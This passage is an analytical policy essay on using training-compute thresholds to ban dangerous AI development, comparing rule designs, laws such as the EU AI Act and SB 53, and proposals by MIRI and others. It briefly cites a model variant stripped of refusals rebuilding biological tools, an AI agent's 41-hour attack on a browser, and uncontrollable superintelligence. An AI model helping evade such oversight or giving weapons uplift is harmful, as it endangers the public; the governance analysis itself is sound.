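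Public institutes have also tried to locate danger levels. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory set "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warning in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The framework covers seven areas, including biological and chemical risks and uncontrolled AI research.

### What a laboratory trial can show

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether models help novices in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the best models of the time without safety classifiers.

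The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% without it) and generally got further through the steps of each task. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

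The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn ordinary novices into capable virologists, and its upper limit makes a threefold improvement on a typical task unlikely. But it is much weaker evidence on smaller effects. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

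A determined small team could work together for years and might include a trained biologist, while these participants worked alone for four hours a day and couldn't ask anyone for help. But the team would have to obtain a working laboratory and materials without attracting attention, which the researchers supplied to the participants. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The models they tested are also more than a year old, and no comparable trial of the 2026 models seems to have been published.

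Even a perfect trial would not settle how much help is too much. Hong and colleagues note that researchers disagree on what counts as meaningful help to a novice. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. If a model makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 13.1%. A government that expects ten attempts a year may find this increase intolerable, but it might accept the same 1.4-fold increase if it expected an attempt only every few decades. The danger level for misuse therefore depends partly on how many people would try, which no test of a model can measure.

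The number who would try isn't zero. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that Anthropic's model refused to help write a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicant was probably not a novice, since they were seeking scientific funding, and may have had a legitimate purpose. But Anthropic could block the request only because it runs the model. If the applicant had used a small team's downloadable model, nobody could have blocked the request.

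### From operations to harm

After choosing a danger level, a government would still have to turn it into a number of training operations. MIRI explains why this is difficult. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's error in predicting text falls as training compute rises. But the error means little by itself, so somebody has to connect it to test scores, and then show that the scores reflect what people can do with the model. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that high scores can fail to reflect this, since the models already outperformed experts on written tests of biology. The predictions also assume that training methods and data stay the same, which they don't.

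The AI researcher Sara Hooker published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. MIRI cites it for two weaknesses besides the effect of better data and algorithms: how compute spent after the main training stage affects ability is poorly understood, and the rules for counting operations are still ambiguous. Heim and Koessler, also in 2024, were more favourable. They wanted governments to use compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding what a developer must do.

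Developments since then have mostly supported the critics. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable, so ranking the two models by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, questions the assumption that the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold separates high-risk models from lower-risk ones. He adds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. Those figures also leave out the compute used to run a model. Astra's attack on the browser, for example, ran for 41 hours with up to 64 subagents.

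Specialised biological models show most clearly why compute is a weak measure of danger. AlphaFold was trained with a hundredth of the compute at which MIRI's draft agreement would start monitoring, and small tools can beat the largest general models at particular tasks. OpenAI compared DNA sequences that Astra designed to bind to certain proteins with designs from Ledidi, a simple program that anyone can download for free. Astra's designs beat Ledidi's only 11% of the time. OpenAI has since dropped the test because another AI model scored the designs, and its predictions may not match real biology.

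On a different task, predicting which altered viral shells would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528, against 0.288 for a simple method built on a free protein model. General models may also help people build specialised ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether AI agents could reproduce biological models from published papers. A version of Astra without its usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance on average, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A small team with a strong general model could therefore build a dangerous biological tool using a tiny training run that falls below every compute threshold yet proposed.

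Compute is a better guide to broad abilities. Automating AI research takes skill at many tasks, as superintelligence presumably would. General ability still rises with compute when methods stay the same, so a compute threshold suits a ban aimed at research automation or superintelligence much better than one aimed at biological weapons.

### A low line under uncertainty

A numerical example can test MIRI's comparison with driving through fog towards a cliff. Suppose a government thinks that reaching the danger level with today's methods takes between 10²⁵ and 10³¹ FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP then leaves a one-in-six chance that a lawful training run would be enough. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ removes that chance. Lowering it again to 10²⁴ adds no safety at first, but it provides a margin for software progress that lasts about two years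 if the compute needed falls threefold a year.

So the argument supports a threshold somewhat below the lowest plausible figure for the danger level, and the threshold therefore depends heavily on that figure. If the government extended its range down to 10²² FLOP, a threshold of 10²⁴ would leave a two-in-nine chance of disaster. The main evidence about the lower end is that no model above 10²⁴ FLOP has yet caused a catastrophe, but this doesn't rule out that better methods would make a run of the same size dangerous.

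Opponents can reply that a threshold chosen without knowing where the danger lies is arbitrary. Such a threshold can needlessly cover harmless models. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered between 20 and 70 more models by mid-2025, none of them dangerous in MIRI's judgement. Experience would not show that the threshold was too low either, because ten years without a catastrophe would look the same whether the danger began at 10²⁵ FLOP or at 10³¹.

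An exact legal threshold is easier to defend when the plausible choices are close together. Most countries set the voting age at 18 even though judgement develops gradually, and setting it at 17 or 19 would change little. This comparison doesn't justify picking a single compute threshold, because the range itself is in dispute and the plausible values differ by factors of a thousand or more.

The objection is strongest against a threshold meant to prevent misuse. Governments can learn from trials, blocked requests and failed attacks, and correct a bad threshold without losing everything. Compute is also the poorest guide to the danger of misuse, and by the developers' own findings, the best models may already be past the threshold. MIRI's argument is strongest for superintelligence, if Scher and colleagues are right that nobody could recover from the first mistake. Research automation is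 the most useful level to watch, because AI speeds up research gradually and outsiders can try to measure the speed-up before it becomes extreme. But those measurements are still rough, as METR's wide estimate shows.

An error in locating the danger level changes the estimate of when the team that spends $100,000 a year could reach it. Each factor of ten in training compute moves that date by about a year and a half if compute needs fall threefold a year, or by ten months if they fall tenfold. If the dangerous model needed 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods instead of 10²⁶, the team would have to wait 7.7 years instead of 4.6 at the threefold rate. If it needed only 10²³ FLOP, the team could afford to train it this year.

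## Which rule a ban should write and enforce

A government that bans dangerous training has to write its rule before anyone knows what level is dangerous. The limit could be a fixed number of operations, a number that falls over time, a fraction of the largest training run, a test score, or a low number of operations combined with restrictions on chips and research. The simplest way to compare these options is to follow one small team under each, today and three years from now.

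The team again spends $100,000 a year, which buys a 10²³ FLOP run today. If chips keep improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, the same money will buy 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP in three years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, that run will match a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run today, and if it falls tenfold, a 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. Suppose reaching the danger level takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The team's run will then fall short of that by a factor of eleven at the slower rate and exceed it at the faster one. A good rule would stop the team before the dangerous run and otherwise leave it alone.

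### One team under five rules

A constant compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't affect the team in this period. Its run is a tenth of the limit today and a third of it in three years, so at the tenfold rate the team lawfully trains a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds partly because a developer who uses less compute to stay under the line usually gets a weaker model. But this is true only if the model design and training algorithm stay the same. After three years of better methods, a developer gives up much less capability by staying under the line.

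Suppose instead that the limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls threefold a year. After about a year and a half, the team can afford a larger run on its yearly budget than the limit allows. After three years the limit is 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, and a run of that size costs about $11,000. If software progress also cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the best legal model never gets better than one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. If the compute needed instead falls tenfold a year, a run at the limit reaches the danger level after 3.8 years.

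To be safe, legislators could cut the compute limit tenfold each year. In three years the largest lawful run would cost about $300, and if progress turned out to be threefold a year, it would achieve only what 2.7 × 10²² FLOP achieves today. The law would then prohibit models far weaker than any it was meant to stop. Fields also improve at different speeds. Even if the schedule were accurate for language models, a team working on a scientific model whose methods had barely changed would lose most of what it could lawfully do.

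If the largest run took 10²⁶ FLOP, a frontier-relative threshold set at a tenth of it starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. The team's run is a hundredth of that limit today and will be at most a thirtieth of it in three years, whether or not the largest runs keep growing.

A capability rule would prohibit any model that reached the danger level on agreed tests. It would not affect the team today, or in three years at the threefold rate. At the tenfold rate the team's model would be illegal by then, but nobody would know until somebody tested the finished model, which is why MIRI prefers compute limits. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe further difficulties with tests in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An inspector has to be sure that the developer has handed over the right model, both sides need to protect their secrets, and the tests have to measure the ability that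 matters. A small team could also choose not to submit its model.

The remaining rule combines a low threshold with limits on chips and research, as MIRI's draft does. The team has to declare its 10²³ FLOP run today. In three years its run will still be lawful if nobody has lowered the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, but it will be less capable if the research limits have slowed software progress. If that progress falls to 1.5× a year, the model will match one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, about one-ninetieth of the danger level. If the research limits fail and progress stays at tenfold a year, the declared run will be as dangerous as under the constant threshold, although inspectors might recognise a forbidden method in the code.

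| Rule | The team now | The team in three years | Who escapes | Harmless work it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP | Lawful | Lawful, even at the danger level | Anyone who waits for better methods | Large harmless runs |
| Threshold falling threefold a year from 10²⁴ FLOP | Lawful | Illegal if one run costs over about $11,000 | Everyone under the line, if progress outruns the schedule for long enough | Large harmless runs, and more small ones each year |
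| Frontier-relative, a tenth of the largest run | Lawful | Lawful, even at the danger level | Everyone well behind the leaders | Harmless runs close to the frontier |
| Tested capability | Lawful | Illegal only at the danger level, and only after training | Anyone who doesn't submit a model | Little, apart from models that the tests wrongly flag |
| 10²⁴ FLOP with limits on chips and research | Must declare its run | Must declare its run, which stays far below the danger level if the limits work | Anyone who does forbidden research unnoticed | Large harmless runs, much general AI research, and small projects that can't afford inspection |

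The falling threshold and the combined rule do best on safety. They work better together because the threshold has to fall less when methods improve more slowly. If methods improved 1.5× a year, a threshold that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 3 × 10²³ after three years, which would still allow nine-tenths of the team's run.

No compute rule in the table covers the small biological tools described earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, recommends compute as at most a first filter in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), much as Heim and Koessler do. That is reasonable advice for a law for choosing which models to examine, but a ban would need a separate rule about what a biological tool is for.

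### A frontier-relative line stops moving under a ban

Suppose a treaty bans any training run larger than a tenth of the largest so far, and the largest used 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit is then 10²⁵ FLOP, and it stays there because no lawful run can set a new record. The rule is therefore a fixed compute threshold and needs lowering like any other.

The formula could even loosen the ban. If a violator trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and the rule counted every run, the lawful limit would rise to 10²⁶. An approved exception, such as a large run for medical research, would have the same effect. Drafters would have to exclude illegal and exceptional runs, so they might as well set a fixed limit.

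They could instead count only the runs of the past two years. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would drop out, the largest remaining run would be 10²⁵, and the limit would fall to 10²⁴. It would keep falling tenfold every two years, or about 3.2× a year. That rate is close to the slower estimates of software progress only because of the fraction and period used in the example. With a one-year window, the limit would fall tenfold a year. A schedule would lower the limit openly, and legislators could debate the rate.

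### What existing laws do when training gets cheaper

None of the AI laws that now use compute thresholds bans training. They place duties on developers above the threshold, and a developer that fulfills those duties may train as large a model as it can afford.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission change this threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Ansari points out that the article has no formula for the change, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically.

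Raising the threshold makes sense for a law meant to supervise a short list of leading models. A ban needs the threshold lowered instead, so a power to adjust it, like the Commission's, would suit a ban only if the law also specified the direction of change.

The Act also lets the Commission designate a model that took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. This power could miss the small team's model, because the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. At the tenfold rate, if the leaders kept up their recent growth, the team's model in three years would be past the danger level in the example but still 2.7 years behind the frontier. If the Commission applied the definition literally, it would have no reason to designate that model.

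President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. A training run of 10²³ operations costs about $100,000 today, so the lower threshold would have applied to some small teams. President Trump revoked the order about fifteen months later, in January 2025. A ban that began as an executive order could end as quickly, though a treaty would be harder to cancel.

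California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. The state then rewrote the act largely on California's pattern, with a revenue test. Illinois SB 315 also has one.

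A revenue test spares companies that can't afford the paperwork. It would make little sense in a ban, because a team with no revenue could train a dangerous model and stay outside the law however low the compute threshold was set. Even without a revenue test, the team in the example would fall outside all three state laws, because its compute would still be a factor of 300 below their thresholds in three years.

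The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls compute thresholds one of the best tools for finding models that need closer scrutiny, and argues that they need a built-in way to be updated. A commenter on MIRI's post warned that a 10²⁴ limit would look extreme beside the EU's and California's thresholds, which the commenter suspected legislators had chosen for political feasibility rather than safety. The comparison is misleading because a company that crosses California's threshold must write reports, while crossing MIRI's would be illegal.

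### Two proposals with a higher cap

*A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes hard limits on training and on the speed at which AI systems run. The table uses the comparison of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Speeds are in FLOP per second, and 10¹⁸ is the speed of about a thousand H100 chips.

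| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Licenses, monitors or requires reports above | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No figure |

A 10²⁷ FLOP run would cost about $1 billion at MIRI's price and would be twice the size of the largest known run. Both plans therefore begin by prohibiting runs larger than any known so far. Fewer companies have to change what they are doing, which governments may find easier to accept. But this threshold also means that Miotti's later plan allows a run a thousand times as large as his 2023 treaty did, and that run could use better methods.

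The small team would be well below the licensing line in both plans. It would match the capability of today's 10²⁷ FLOP run with about 10²⁴ FLOP or less, after 6.2 years if compute needs fell threefold a year or 3.4 years if they fell tenfold. An unchanged cap couldn't last the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for. At the threefold rate, the run would shrink to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by then, which one H100 could do in about five minutes. The trend may not hold for 20 years, but even at 1.5× a year the run would need only 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The plan also relies on international institutions, which would have to provide most of the 20 years.

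Aguirre acknowledges this problem. He cites a study in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and writes that if this holds for the most capable systems, a compute limit would not be useful for long. He adds that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably wouldn't stop a general AI system capable of serious social disruption. His cap is a backstop against superintelligence, and he relies on licensing and strict liability for weaker but still dangerous systems. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm without anyone having to prove carelessness.

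Developers could escape strict liability by showing that their model was below a compute threshold, which he sets at least ten times lower than his caps. The small team would qualify easily, and at the tenfold rate it would still qualify in three years, with a model better than any that 10²⁶ FLOP can train today. This exemption has the same weakness as a constant threshold, and the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a team that can't pay damages.

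The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* handle copying from stronger models better. Aguirre counts the compute behind a distilled model as its own training plus the training of the larger model that taught it. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute of the original. Discarded trial runs don't count if a person chose which model to keep, but they presumably would if an AI system chose, so a team that used automated researchers could accumulate a large total.

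If the small team distils a model from an open one that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Aguirre's accounting gives the new model a total of 4.1 × 10²⁴, far below his cap. With a 10²⁴ limit, the same accounting would outlaw nearly every model distilled from today's leading open models, including a translation model small enough for a phone. MIRI's draft avoids this with a separate 10²³ limit on further training. Any ban that combines a low cap with full accounting of the original model's compute would need a similar exception to avoid effectively banning most work by small teams.

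### Who would lower the line

Aguirre's plan starts with the US government asking companies to stop runs that might exceed the cap. Later, an international agency would set the limits in agreement with the countries that had signed. It could lower them "if necessary to compensate for better algorithms", but could raise them only if it judged this safe, for example if there were provable safety guarantees. It is sensible to require much stronger evidence to loosen a limit than to tighten it when a mistake could be irreversible. But Aguirre doesn't name a measure of how much the algorithms have improved.

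In *A Narrow Path*, as Aguirre describes it, a single international body would do all frontier development. That body would know better than anyone how efficient training had become, but as the only organisation permitted to work at the frontier, it might have an interest in keeping others' limits low, so an outside panel would have to check its evidence.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements. They generally agreed that several groups should help set thresholds and that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes, but they disagreed about the purpose of training compute thresholds.

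Regulators could use capability tests as evidence without making them the rule. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government learn to measure frontier models on a common scale, such as Epoch AI's index. The government would add private tests that developers can't train for, and use the results to adjust rules on how companies allocate compute. The paper also suggests capping the capability of the models a company may use to automate AI research, with a cap that might rise over time. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants national regulators to oversee models above both compute thresholds and general-intelligence benchmarks.

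For a ban, the most useful measurement would be the least compute anyone had used to reach a given score. Regulators could get it by testing models from the runs they monitor. The scores would still be too rough to decide whether a single model was legal, as the wide interval for Kimi K2.6 showed. This matters less when scores only help set next year's compute limit, because regulators can average over many models.

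Delay is a bigger problem. If an agency reviews the limit once a year and governments take another six months to approve a change, the limit may be eighteen months out of date. At the threefold rate, a run at the limit would by then achieve what took 5 times as much compute at the last review. At the tenfold rate, it would achieve what took 32 times as much. Drafters who want to hold capability at a given level should therefore set the initial limit lower by that factor.

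The treaty should also settle what happens when governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft, a deadlock leaves the threshold where it is. A treaty could instead lower the threshold every year unless the United States and China both agreed to suspend the cut. A deadlock would then hold capability roughly constant, which is the purpose of the ban.

If the automatic cut lowered the limit tenfold a year while methods improved only 1.5× a year, the law would be about 300 times stricter after three years than intended. Cutting the limit threefold a year, with an annual correction, seems a reasonable compromise, since it uses the rate with the longest record and lets the agency cut faster when monitored runs show faster improvement.

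### How low a line can go

Scher and Thiergart would prefer that governments approve a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe, before anyone builds that system. They think the field doesn't yet understand safety well enough for inspectors to verify such a case, so they use training compute as a substitute. Inspectors can count operations, but only on machines they know about and can access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

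Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain feasible as the compute threshold falls. In the worst case, a government can cut power to a monitored site. Inspectors can track new chips from the factory because so few companies make advanced chips.

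Small sites are harder to find than large ones, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. They describe their analysis as only technical, and legal disputes, commercial secrecy or objections to foreign inspectors could make a rule unworkable sooner.

Inspection costs also rise at sites that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than a tenth of a megawatt. Many do no AI training, but an inspectorate responsible for the smaller ones would have at least seven times as many places to consider. Each visit would also cost more relative to the work inspected: a $20,000 inspection would add 2% to the cost of a million-dollar run but triple the cost of a $10,000 one. A government that wanted to keep harmless small teams in business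 would have to pay for the inspections itself.

The rule eventually covers ordinary computers. Aguirre notes that as chips get faster, a speed limit covers smaller clusters and eventually single chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses a proposal called Plan A, which would not restrict consumer hardware at first. If production of consumer chips seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, Plan A would limit sales through tradable permits, redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or both. Either measure would affect people who have nothing to do with AI, such as those who buy graphics cards for games.

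Better monitoring technology may arrive too late to help. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP fell threefold a year, it would be between 2.4 × 10²¹ and 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the time these chips were widespread. One H100 could perform the larger run in four weeks and the smaller in under two days. If restrictions on research slowed progress to 1.5× a year, the limit would fall only to between 10²³ and 4 × 10²² FLOP, still above the level where MIRI's monitoring starts.

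Improvements in enforcement also extend the ban for longer when progress is slower. If inspectors learn to enforce a limit ten times lower, the ban lasts one more year if progress is tenfold a year, about two more if it is threefold, and nearly six more if it is 1.5×.

### Acting early or relying on defence

Some researchers conclude that governments should act while the dangerous runs are still large. Barnett recommends steps that wouldn't stop anyone from training today, such as locating AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated, funding monitoring research, and starting US-China talks. He also wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from cloud providers. The team in the example could still rent, so the policy would barely affect it, but it would give a few large companies more control over who can do AI research.

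Barnett argues for early action because nobody will know when it has become too late. Researchers can't say how many dispersed chips are too many, or predict before training a model what it will be able to do. He adds that a ban lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. Sceptics can answer that an argument from missing warning signs would justify the same measures even in years when the danger was remote. That is a good reason to begin with cheap, reversible steps such as a register of chips, which a government can abandon if the danger fails to appear.

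For misuse, Toner concludes instead that governments should spend the money on defence, because a rule that has to cover more people every year will eventually fail. Defences such as vaccines and screening DNA orders also don't require inspectors to visit small teams.

For misuse, a ban can combine the two approaches. If reaching the danger level takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and inspectors can enforce a limit down to 10²², a ban that keeps lowering its limit gives defenders about eight years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or four if it falls tenfold. Once the defences against a particular danger work, a government can stop lowering the limit for that danger and let small teams use better methods freely.

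No foreseeable defence against a system that nobody could control would allow the line to stop falling. Aguirre accepts that compute limits may eventually become irrelevant, and that governments would then need rules based directly on capability or risk, but he still thinks the time gained would be valuable. Barnett warns that if a dangerous model exists by then, governments would have to monitor the chips that run it as well as those that train new ones. A government that mainly fears superintelligence has the strongest reason to accept limits on research, because slower progress would do the most to delay the point when compute limits become irrelevant.
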